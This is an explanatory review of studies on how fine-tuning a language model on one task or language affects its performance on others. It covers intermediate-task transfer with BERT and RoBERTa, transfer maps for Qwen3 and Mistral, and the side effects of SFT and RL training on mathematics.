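These experiments used one source task at a time. In *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a model for program code, on up to three source tasks in sequence before the target task. The four tasks they used included finding defects and translating Java into C#. Depending on the order, performance on the target rose by up to 6% or fell by up to 4%.

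### Can tagging parts of speech help a model answer questions?

Vu, Wang and colleagues covered far more pairs in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020). They used 33 tasks, 11 each for classifying texts, answering questions and labelling every word. They tried every source task with every target task on a small BERT model with 110 million weights. They tested each pair with full training sets, with the target task limited to 1,000 examples, and with both tasks limited to 1,000 examples each. They also developed ways to predict which source task would work best.

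The main measure is relative gain, so a rise from 20 to 30 counts as 50%. With full training sets, the best source from the target's own class raised the score by 5.4% on average. With 1,000 target examples, the gain was 47.0%. Sources from other classes usually helped less but still improved the scores on many targets. These averages are for the best of about ten sources, so they overstate the gain to expect from a source picked at random.

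With little target data, the closest sources could help far more than the rest. BERT fine-tuned on 1,000 SNLI examples reached 46.7% accuracy. Training it on MNLI beforehand raised that to 79.5%, while none of the other sources raised it above 56.4%.

BERT's result on DROP is hard to explain by task similarity alone. DROP consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and answering them often requires counting or arithmetic. With 1,000 DROP examples, BERT scored 19.4, but it scored about 60 if it first learned to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on. The table compares this result with those for three other target tasks, using tagged newspaper text as the source.

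| Target | 1,000 examples, no source | 1,000 examples, tagging first | Full data, no source | Full data, tagging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 19.4 | 59.5 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| SQuAD-1: finding answers in Wikipedia passages | 26.8 | 14.7 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| STS-B: rating how similar two sentences are | 29.9 | 68.7 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| SST-2: film reviews | 77.5 | 56.9 | 91.9 | 91.2 |

A distant source could thus help or hurt a great deal when target data were scarce. With full training sets, all four effects shrank to less than a point. The effects for altered sentences were also largest with the least target data.

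BERT's gain on DROP may not reflect better reading. SQuAD-1 also requires finding answers in Wikipedia passages, and tagging cut BERT's score there nearly in half. If tagging had taught BERT something useful about finding answers, both scores should have risen. BERT also scored 54.1 on DROP with its features frozen and only the readout trained on the full training set, far above the 22.4 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

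Training on 1,000 yes-or-no questions also raised the DROP score, to 49.1, though BERT had probably learned only to give the same answer to all of them, since its accuracy on those questions was 62.2% and did not vary across 20 runs. A model that makes little use of the passage may therefore do well on DROP by giving some default answer. Vu and colleagues trained only on DROP questions whose answer appears in the passage but tested on all DROP questions, which might help such a default answer score well. They did not test this explanation and describe the DROP result as difficult to explain.

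DROP also inflates the average relative gain for word-labelling sources and question-answering targets with 1,000 examples. The average is 39.2%, but DROP's 209% gain accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. The average also excludes targets that no source helped.

The gain on STS-B is harder to dismiss, but its baseline was very weak. BERT scored 3.6 after one pass through the 1,000 examples, 22.8 after two and 29.9 after three, so it was still improving when training stopped. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, a larger BERT scored 88.1 on the same task with 1,000 examples, in the best of 20 runs. A source task might close much of such a gap just by putting the model in a state from which it learns faster, without teaching it anything specific to the target.

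### Steadier training or transferred skills?

Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset sometimes fails, leaving the model no better than guessing. Phang and colleagues found that training on a source task first makes such failures rarer. When they fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 film-review examples, five of 20 runs failed without a source task and one failed with it. If a source task mainly prevents failures, it will raise the average score even if the best run doesn't improve.

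In *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works* (2021), Chang and Lu separated the two effects. For each pair of tasks, they trained RoBERTa 36 times with different settings and random seeds, then compared both the mean and the best score. They started with HellaSwag, one of the best sources in Pruksachatkun and colleagues' study. Each HellaSwag example gives the beginning of a scene and four possible continuations, three of them written by a machine. The usual explanation for its success was that it teaches common sense.

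To test this, Chang and Lu removed the beginnings of the scenes, so the model saw only the four continuations and had to pick the one that a machine had not written. They also built a new source task from 30,000 Wikipedia sentences. They cut each sentence in half, had the language model GPT-2 write three false endings, and trained RoBERTa to pick the real one. RoBERTa had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining, so the text itself offered little new.

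Both sources worked about as well as the original HellaSwag on all the targets, including questions about social situations and inference from clinical notes. Neither source contains medical knowledge, so neither can have helped with the clinical notes by supplying it. Training on as few as 2,000 examples of the HellaSwag version without beginnings noticeably improved results on three targets.

The original HellaSwag may not teach much common sense either. RoBERTa, after training on it, scored 84.8% on the full test questions and still scored 65.0% when their beginnings were removed, while guessing would get 25%. The model was evidently relying in part on traces of machine writing.

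Not every simple source task worked. Chang and Lu also tried the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, and a version of HellaSwag with the words of the false endings shuffled. They report the change in mean and best accuracy on three target tasks.

| Source task | Clinical inference, mean / best | Word meaning in context, mean / best | Pronouns, mean / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | +1.3 / +0.2 | +3.9 / −0.3 | −1.6 / −3.8 |
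| Spotting shuffled endings | +1.4 / 0.0 | +2.8 / −0.9 | −1.7 / −3.5 |

On the first two targets, the mean score rose while the best score barely changed or fell, which is what steadier training would produce. On the pronoun task, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, both fell. A true-or-false format is therefore not enough to make a source task helpful. Chang and Lu suppose that a widely useful source task trains RoBERTa to gather the meaning of a whole text at the position the classifier reads, which its pretraining never required. Phang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for GPT, but neither team tested it directly.

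Steadier training can't be the whole explanation. In Phang and colleagues' RTE experiments, the baseline and the model trained on MNLI were each the best of 20 runs, so rescuing failed runs could not have produced the 13-point gain. In Vu and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 SNLI examples, accuracy without a source task averaged 46.7% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so even a lucky run would have fallen far short of the 79.5% reached after training on MNLI. In both cases the source and target were the same task, and the model seems to have reused a specific skill.

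Reuse of a skill fits the large gains between inference datasets, steadier training fits the smaller gains that many unrelated sources brought to small target datasets, and forgetting fits some of the losses. It is hard to tell how much each contributes in a given pair of tasks, because most of the studies report either an average or a best score, and only Chang and Lu compared the two systematically.

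### Relevant and irrelevant text

In many of these pairs, the source and target differ in both the task and the kind of text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) changed only the text. They used domain-adaptive pretraining, which continued training RoBERTa to fill in hidden words, on one of four large collections: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled tasks from the same domain.

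A model might improve just because it has trained for longer. The experiment therefore included control models that continued pretraining on a domain with a very different vocabulary before fine-tuning. For the news tasks, for example, the control model continued pretraining on computer science papers. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Target task | Domain | No further pretraining | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
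|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | Biomedical | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in abstracts | Biomedical | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purposes of citations | Computer science | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations between scientific terms | Computer science | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | News | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topics | News | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
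| Helpfulness of reviews | Reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Film sentiment | Reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Further pretraining on relevant text improved seven of the eight scores and left the other unchanged. Irrelevant text lowered five, raised two and left one unchanged. Relevant text gave the higher score every time, so the extra training alone does not explain the gains. Domain similarity matters even when the pretraining task stays the same.

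Some of these differences are uncertain. The partisan-news task has only 65 test articles, and its score varied by about five points between runs, so the loss of ten points from irrelevant text may be an overestimate. The citation scores varied about as much, which makes the gain of 3.4 points from news articles doubtful. The four tasks with large labelled sets changed by less than two points in either direction, again a sign that plentiful target data mask the effect of earlier training.

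The benefit also depended on RoBERTa's original pretraining text, which already included news. Further training on news articles did not improve its predictions of hidden words in other news articles, though the same kind of training improved predictions in the other three domains. When Gururangan and colleagues trained a model on news, which shares about 40% of its common words with reviews, before fine-tuning it on the review tasks, it scored 65.5 on helpfulness and 95.0 on film sentiment. It avoided the small loss on film sentiment that followed training on biomedical papers.

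A much smaller collection could be as useful as a large one if it was close enough to the target. Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining on only the target task's unlabelled training texts. This improved all eight scores over plain RoBERTa and beat pretraining on the large domain collections on five of them.

### A recent check in small vision models

*Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bridge, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example of harm from a mismatched source, though in images and in a very small model, with 4.8 million weights. The model was pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches of photographs, then fine-tuned to outline pets, which requires a label for every pixel. Between these two stages, some copies were trained on about 14,000 photographs of scenes, each with a single label such as "forest" or "mountain".

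The team tested 18 combinations of the number of pretraining images and the number of labelled pet photographs, running each three times. They scored the predicted outlines by dividing the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area the two cover, averaged over the kinds of region. The scene task lowered this score in all 18 combinations. With 200,000 pretraining images and 250 pet photographs, it lowered the score from 57.1% to 49.9%. With 100,000 pretraining images and 6,000 pet photographs, the score fell by only 0.2 points.

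In Bridge and colleagues' results, the mismatched stage removed only part of the benefit of pretraining, although they write that it negates the benefits. Without any pretraining, the model scored 43.7% with 250 pet photographs, so the scene task cancelled about half of the 13-point gain from pretraining. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the model still beat one with no pretraining.

The scene task also used aggressive fine-tuning. Training made 200 passes through the photographs, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was eight times that of pretraining. Gentler fine-tuning might have done less damage, but the team did not vary these settings.

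A separate test compared different kinds of labels by training only a readout to classify each patch as pet, background or ambiguous. The readout was right 79.5% of the time with the pretrained features and 76.1% after the scene task. Training on one label per pet photograph gave 78.6%, slightly below pretraining alone, even though the photographs came from the target dataset. Training with a separate target for each patch gave 93.3%. In this small model, the source task helped only when it required the same kind of spatial detail as the target.

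## How do tasks and languages affect one another in current language models?

Training a current language model on one task can improve its performance on a second, even when training on the second makes it worse at the first. Siboni and Rostami found several such pairs among eight tasks built from the same scientific papers. They also found that one unsuitable source task can cancel most of the benefit of six others. Some languages also gain much more than others from the same training. Researchers disagree about how much these patterns depend on the training data and how much on the model.

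Most of these experiments test a model on the target without training it on that target, so later training can't hide harm from the earlier fine-tuning, as it often did with BERT. They use openly available models with at most 32 billion weights.

### Eight tasks from one set of papers

Siboni and Rostami wanted tasks that asked different things about subject matter that was as similar as possible. They took 110 papers on motor control and its disorders, and used the 88 oldest for training and the 22 newest for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of question. Four have short or fixed answers: filling in a blank, matching terms to definitions, multiple choice with one right answer, and multiple choice with several. The other four require written answers: definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions, and critiques of a study's methods.

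The study comprises 751 fine-tuning runs on Mistral-24B and five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Each run used LoRA and made one pass through 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen sources. Seven possible sources give 127 mixtures for each target, too many to try them all. For each of the two largest models, Siboni and Rostami trained 94 mixtures, 53 of which left out multi-hop questions, and fitted a simple model to the results:

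accuracy on T = μ(T) + Σ β(S→T) · z(S) + ε

Here z(S) is 1 if the mixture includes source S and 0 if it doesn't, β(S→T) is the effect on target T of including S, μ(T) is a constant for each target, and ε is the remaining error. The model is additive because each source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. Because the total number of examples is fixed, β also includes the effect of having fewer examples from the other sources.

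Siboni and Rostami then centred the effects by subtracting the average β for each target. Each centred effect is the change in accuracy when a source replaces an average one. They call the full set of these effects a transfer map. The table shows half of the map for Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. The last row shows the averages they subtracted.

| Source | Definitions | Causal explanations | Multi-hop questions | Critiques |
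|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | – | +2.49 | +5.27 | +2.33 |
| Causal explanations | −2.25 | – | +2.55 | +3.11 |
| Multi-hop questions | −1.24 | +10.71 | – | −3.85 |
| Critiques | +0.69 | −2.37 | −9.72 | – |
| Filling in a blank | +0.62 | −1.86 | +1.27 | −0.58 |
| Matching terms | +0.35 | −2.72 | +0.75 | −0.14 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | +0.66 | −2.53 | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | +1.16 | −3.72 | −0.09 | −0.69 |
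| Average effect of adding a source | −0.68 | +2.40 | −0.17 | +0.40 |

Adding the last row to an entry gives the effect of including that source in a mixture, which sometimes changes the conclusion. For example, critiques look harmful to causal explanations because their entry is −2.37, but adding them to a mixture barely changes accuracy (+0.03).

The effect of one task on another often depends on which one the model is trained on. Training on definitions raises multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points relative to an average source, while training on multi-hop questions lowers accuracy on definitions. Training on multi-hop questions raises accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points, but the reverse gain is only 2.6. Among the 28 pairs of tasks, the two directions differed by more than the statistical uncertainty in 14 pairs for Qwen3-32B and 13 for Mistral-24B. They had clearly opposite signs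 in three pairs for Qwen3-32B and four for Mistral-24B.

Fine-tuning on critiques lowered scores on multi-hop questions the most, by 9.7 points on Qwen3-32B and 9.6 on Mistral-24B. Answer length doesn't explain the drop, since fine-tuning on definitions raised those scores even though the reference answers for the two tasks are similar in length, averaging 32 words for definitions and 37 for critiques. Siboni and Rostami leave open what makes one task interfere with another.

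### What one bad source can cost

Training Qwen3-32B on all seven sources raised accuracy only from 20% to 22% on multi-hop questions and from 7% to 8% on critiques. Siboni and Rostami then kept only the sources whose effects were positive before centring. For multi-hop questions, they dropped critiques and both kinds of multiple choice, and accuracy reached 34% with the same number of training examples. Nearly all the expected gain there came from dropping critiques, because both kinds of multiple choice had effects close to zero. When they selected sources for critiques in the same way, accuracy on critiques reached 16%.

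Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training the selected mixtures. Over eight combinations of model, corpus and target, the predicted gains were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, they predicted a gain of 9.9 points over training on everything and measured 11.9, averaged over three runs. For causal explanations on the same model, they predicted a gain of 2.6 points and measured a loss of 0.9, which may be due to chance.

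The gains depend on an automatic scoring rule, which counts a written answer as correct if its sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are close enough to those of a reference answer that GPT-5-mini wrote. No person checked the answers. The rule also treats one-sentence answers differently from longer ones, so a change in style can change the score. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the multi-hop gain on Qwen3-32B hardly changed (11.4 points), but an 8.6-point gain on critiques with Mistral-24B disappeared.

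The results also have two other possible explanations. The eight tasks came from the same papers but only partly from the same passages, so some of the effect of a task may come from its text. And a mixture with fewer sources has more examples of each (1,500 with four sources, 857 with seven), so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of dropping critiques from the effect of more practice on the remaining sources.

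The order of the examples also matters, though the additive model ignores it. Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on a block of definitions and a block of critiques, using the same examples in both orders. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher when the definitions came last. Their predictions of such effects from the transfer map held for only one of the five pairs of sources they had chosen as tests.

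### Similar sources and measured sources

Choosing the sources most similar to the target takes less computation. Siboni and Rostami tested this by choosing the sources whose sample questions and answers had average embeddings closest to the target's. They also tried two methods that measure transfer directly. In the first, they trained on each source alone, ranked the sources by the resulting score on the target, and mixed the best ones. In the second, they used only the best single source. The table shows how many points the mixture selected from the transfer map scored above each alternative, with one training run per mixture.

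| Model and target | All seven sources | Most similar sources | Best-ranked sources | Best single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, causal explanations | +1.2 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, multi-hop questions | +13.2 | +3.1 | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, critiques | +8.6 | +8.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B, causal explanations | +2.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −2.1 |
| Mistral-24B, multi-hop questions | +17.2 | +9.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
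| Mistral-24B, critiques | +7.8 | +7.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |

Choosing sources by similarity did clearly worse on multi-hop questions and critiques. When Siboni and Rostami repeated the comparison with three and five similar sources, the gap on these targets ranged from 3.1 to 15.9 points. A similarity score is the same in both directions and measures only resemblance, so a source that harms the target can score as high as one that helps it. For critiques, the similar sources always included multi-hop questions, the most harmful source. For multi-hop questions with Mistral-24B, the three most similar sources left out the worst source, critiques, but still fell short because they also left out the most helpful one, definitions.

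On most targets, ranking sources by their measured effect worked about as well as the additive model, and the best single source sometimes did better. Training on one source did reduce performance on other tasks more than training on the selected mixtures, which scored 2.7 points higher on those tasks on average. The results therefore support measuring transfer rather than guessing it from similarity, but they don't show that the additive model is the best way to use the measurements.

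### Do more source tasks help?

Several studies found that accuracy on new tasks rises with the number of training tasks. Siboni and Rostami prove that such a rise shows only that added tasks help on average.

Suppose that three sources change accuracy on a target by +5, +2 and −4 points, and that the number of sources has no effect of its own. Now suppose that the effects are +4, +1 and −5, and that every source adds a bonus of one point for making the mixture more varied. Both descriptions predict the same accuracy for every mixture, so we can't distinguish them however much data we collect. In general, the number of sources is the sum of all the z(S), so adding a constant c to every β and subtracting c from the bonus for each source leaves every prediction unchanged.

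The second part of the proof shows that the slope of accuracy against the number of sources is a weighted average of the individual sources' effects, with equal weights if every source appears equally often among mixtures of each size. In the example, the effects are +5, +2 and −4, so accuracy would rise by an average of one point with each added source. Dropping the third source would raise accuracy by four points, but a developer who saw only the average might conclude that it is best to use all three.

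In the experiments, the choice of sources in a mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on Qwen3-32B, after removing differences between targets. The number of sources explained 11%. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and less than 1%. As the number of sources increased, accuracy rose for causal explanations but fell for definitions.

In a study of robots, adding a task helped a lot on average. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, started with a network that controls a simulated robot arm and kept its weights fixed. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, an editor, to correct the arm's movements. They tested the editor on 18 tasks it had not trained on, running each attempt with and without the editor from the same starting position. An attempt counts as rescued if only the robot with the editor succeeded, and as harmed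 if only the robot without it did. Without an editor, the robot succeeded in about 23% of attempts.

| Tasks used to train the editor | Rescued (%) | Harmed (%) | Success with the editor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 22.8 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 23.1 |
| 112 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 50.0 |

The editor trained on two tasks succeeded in 93.5% of attempts at those two but ruined almost everything else. With 16 tasks, rescues and harm roughly cancelled out, so the average success rate barely changed despite large effects in both directions.

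The 112-task editor's longer training doesn't explain its lead. It had reached 44.2% after about 51,000 updates, half as many as the 16-task editor received in total. The training method also mattered, as five other methods reached between 39.2% and 45.1% with the same 16 tasks. The trend comes from one set of simulated tasks, with one training run for each fully trained editor. In a different simulator, an editor trained on four tasks lowered success on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%, but Huang and colleagues lacked the resources to train it on more tasks.

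These results are consistent with those of Siboni and Rostami. In the robot study, each new task added its own demonstrations and practice, while in the language study each new task replaced examples of the others. Adding robot tasks also added scenes similar to those in the test. And since Huang and colleagues did not measure the effect of each source separately, some of the 112 tasks may have done harm that was outweighed by the benefit of the others.

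### Hidden differences between datasets

In most earlier experiments, each task came from a separate dataset, so tasks also differed in subject, answer length and how often each label occurs. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* reports one such experiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on nine datasets, one at a time, and tested each version on all the tasks. The table shows some of the results in percent accuracy. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and Flipkart is an Indian online shop.

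| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K | Writing code | Flipkart reviews | Amazon reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | 45.0 | 20.5 | 46.1 | 21.6 | 49.7 |
| Code | 19.2 | 29.4 | 70.9 | 28.1 | 51.2 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 21.8 | 92.7 | 38.7 | 77.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 13.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 69.1 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 22.2 | 85.6 | 31.4 | 91.5 |

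Transfer again depended on direction. Training on code raised the mathematics score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.1. Training on Flipkart reviews raised the mathematics score by 4.8 points, but training on mathematics lowered accuracy on Flipkart reviews by 17.5. Training on Amazon reviews, which look like the closest match to Flipkart reviews, lowered Flipkart accuracy by 23.6 points, while training on film reviews raised it by 22.

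The labels may explain much of this. The Amazon dataset has five equally common star ratings, while the Flipkart dataset has three labels and 81% of its reviews are positive. A model that has learned to spread its answers over five ratings would do badly on Flipkart, however well it judged opinions. The untuned model scored 63.6%, lower than it would get by always answering "positive", so part of the gain from training on film reviews may come from answering "positive" more often. After training on MNLI, the inference dataset, the model scored 5.9% on Flipkart reviews. A score that far below guessing suggests the model was giving the wrong kind of answer.

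One experiment tested the effect of label frequencies by raising the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to 50% while keeping the task the same. Accuracy on film reviews was 57.8% after this training, compared with 77.2% after training on the original data. The new model labeled far too many film reviews negative. Since negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, it may have learned to treat long reviews as negative.

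The evidence on answer length is weaker. Training on code improved GSM8K scores by 9.4 points, compared with 3.6 for a dataset of bare arithmetic, and code answers are closer in length to worked solutions. But code differs from arithmetic in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary length alone. In another test, they trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels and got about the same results on other tasks as with correct labels. But even with correct labels, the model scored only 3.3% on GSM8K in that test, far below the 13.0% in the main results, so the test is weak evidence about what caused the main transfer.

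### The same task in another language

Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared the effects of changing the task and changing the language, using the same examples in all eleven languages. Each source had only about 200 to 300 training examples, and the resulting changes from the model before fine-tuning were correspondingly small.

| Source and target | Average change (points) | Improved (%) | Fell by at least 1 point (%) |
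|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different language | +1.25 | 66.4 | 7.1 |
| Different task, same language | +0.81 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| Different task, different language | +0.78 | 57.7 | 9.5 |

On average, changing the language reduced transfer less than changing the task did. When the task was already different, changing the language as well made almost no further difference. Dymkiewicz and colleagues advise developers to prefer sources with the same task as the target.

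But the averages hide large differences between the four benchmarks. The next table shows how much each benchmark gained from training on the same task in other languages and from training on other tasks in the same language.

| Target | Same task, other languages | Other tasks, same language |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: school science | +0.41 | +0.03 |
| Global-MMLU: knowledge of many subjects | +0.69 | +2.78 |
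| HellaSwag: how a scene continues | −0.03 | +0.52 |
| TruthfulQA: common misconceptions | +3.91 | −0.10 |

The advantage of using the same task comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA. Without it, the average gain from the same task in another language falls from 1.25 to 0.36 points. For Global-MMLU and HellaSwag, other tasks were better sources. The models learned to reproduce whole questions and answers on TruthfulQA, but only to give the letter of the right option on the other three tasks. TruthfulQA's large gain may therefore be partly due to the training format.

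Training on any of the other three benchmarks improved Global-MMLU scores, but training on Global-MMLU changed scores on those benchmarks by an average of only 0.03 points. Even training on Global-MMLU in another language lowered the Global-MMLU score by at least a point in 21.5% of cases. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that models use knowledge and reasoning patterns from the other tasks to answer Global-MMLU questions. But training on a few hundred questions can hardly add much new knowledge, so it more likely helped the models use knowledge they already had.

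Languages also differed more as targets of transfer than as sources. When the task stayed the same, the average gain ranged from 0.60 points for Bengali to 2.13 for Spanish as targets, and from 0.97 points for Bengali to 1.53 for English as sources. The largest single gain was from Portuguese to Spanish, at 2.99 points. Pairs of languages with more similar grammar tended to transfer better, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between grammatical distance and gain. However, Bengali gained more from English (0.91 points) than from its close relative Hindi (0.67).

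Fine-tuning on English can improve a model's performance in other languages. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models only on English data and saw improvements on Japanese and Chinese knowledge tests.

Some targets gain from almost any source because their own training data are poor. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) reports an example from entity matching, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. On one dataset, one type of model scored 41% higher on average after training on other datasets than after training on that dataset's own examples, probably because those examples did not represent the test well.

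### Does transfer depend on the data or on the model?

Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer depends mainly on the data, which would let a developer measure it on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. Their transfer maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88, and those for the smaller Qwen3 models correlated with the 32B map at 0.76 to 0.92. Training on critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points in every model. Smaller models trained on mixtures selected using the 32B map outperformed those trained on all the data in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.4 points on average.

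The map did change with the data. The map for a second collection, of abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, correlated with the first two maps at only 0.28 and 0.55. This comparison is less reliable because the second collection also had much less training data and a tenth as many test questions.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found similar agreement for pretraining. They trained language models from scratch on ten collections of text and measured the loss on six tests. Much the same collections gave a low loss for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, even on tests where the small models did no better than chance. The agreement was weaker on two question-answering tests, particularly for their smallest models.

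In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) fine-tuned two small models on the same 2,000 chat conversations and tested them on GSM8K. They tried six versions of the experiment, each training different parts of the network. In every version, accuracy fell for Qwen3.5-0.8B, by up to 16.0 points, and rose for Falcon-H1-0.5B, by up to 10.9 points.

Both models combine attention, which lets each word draw on any earlier word, with a recurrent part that keeps a running summary. Qwen alternates the two in successive layers, while Falcon runs them side by side and adds the results. Borobia and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to this difference in design. But the models also differ in size and pretraining, so comparing them can't establish the cause. The team ran each version once and used only 128 to 256 test questions. With that many questions, chance is unlikely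 to produce a difference of 16 points, but it may explain differences of a few points.

The two sides also use different baselines. Siboni and Rostami compare each source with the average source, which removes any gain or loss that a model gets from fine-tuning in general. Borobia and colleagues compare each model with its untuned version, which leaves that general effect in. Their results for all three training sets, with every eligible part of the network trained, show how much this matters:

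| Fine-tuned on | Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K (%) | Falcon-H1-0.5B on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.7 | 38.3 |
| School mathematics | 37.5 | 50.4 |
| Chat | 14.1 | 43.0 |
| Code | 7.8 | 35.9 |

Compared with no fine-tuning, chat training raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Yet both models score highest after training on mathematics, then chat, then code. A tentative explanation is that the data may determine which source is better, while the model determines whether a given source helps at all. However, three sources will often fall in the same order by chance, and in two of the six versions Qwen did better after code than after chat. Code also lowered both scores here, but in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, which used a different code dataset, it raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2 3B by 9.4 points.

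Two larger studies give results between these positions. Harada and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights each, on ten datasets and tested them on 12 benchmarks. The overall pattern was similar enough that about five underlying factors accounted for over 90% of the variation. But two datasets could have similar effects across the benchmarks in one model and conflicting effects in another.

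Dymkiewicz and colleagues attribute 41% of the variation in their results to the target and 9% to the model. The choice of model may still matter more than that, because another 40% was not explained by model, source or target alone. The nine models also differed in which targets gained most from a given source. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, agreement was typically between 0.03 and 0.13. Noise probably accounts for some of these differences, since many of the effects in this study were under a point. The effects that Siboni and Rostami compared were much larger.

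Results also vary with the fine-tuning method. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with LoRA matrices of different widths. Widening them from 8 to 128 raised the average gain from 0.49 to 0.92 points, but also raised the share of harmed targets from 3.8% to 18.8%. When they trained all the weights instead, the average effect was nearly the same, but individual effects went in the same direction as with LoRA in only about 67% of cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a small gain in one setup will still be a gain in another, even with the same model and data.

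## Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Training a language model on mathematics often improves it at other reasoning tasks, especially science questions, but can make it worse at following instructions or answering simple questions. In direct comparisons, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has caused more of this damage than reinforcement learning (RL). Part of the difference may come from the settings used with each method, and RL also causes some forgetting. Developers often train on mathematics because a program can check the answers, so these side effects matter beyond mathematics.

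### An audit of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 openly available reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks covered mathematics, and four covered other kinds of reasoning, such as programming and science. The other four, which they called non-reasoning tasks, included following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

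They summarised each model with a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks, they averaged the relative change in score from before training to after, divided it by the average relative change in mathematics, and multiplied by 100. If mathematics scores rise by 50% and scores on other reasoning tasks rise by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 20.

Of the 15 models in the detailed results, all nine trained with SFT got worse at the non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained with RL got better. Eight of the nine SFT models and all six RL models improved at other kinds of reasoning.

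However, the two groups also had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, which could already follow requests and so had more ability to lose. All six RL models started from base models, which had only been pretrained. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on questions from the same collection. The index for non-reasoning tasks was −56.6 after SFT and +38.9 after RL. But that collection included chemistry and business questions, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of mathematics.

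### The same problems, two training methods

Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with the right final answer. They trained one SFT model on solutions with reasoning traces, the long working before the answer, and another on solutions without them. For RL, the model being trained wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The table gives percent accuracy.

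| Benchmark | Before training | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500: mixed mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench: olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
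| LiveCodeBench: programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench: planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA: healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA: questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval: spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

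RL raised all 12 scores, though the gain on IFEval was under a point. Each SFT model improved on five benchmarks and got worse on seven, including one of the four mathematics benchmarks.

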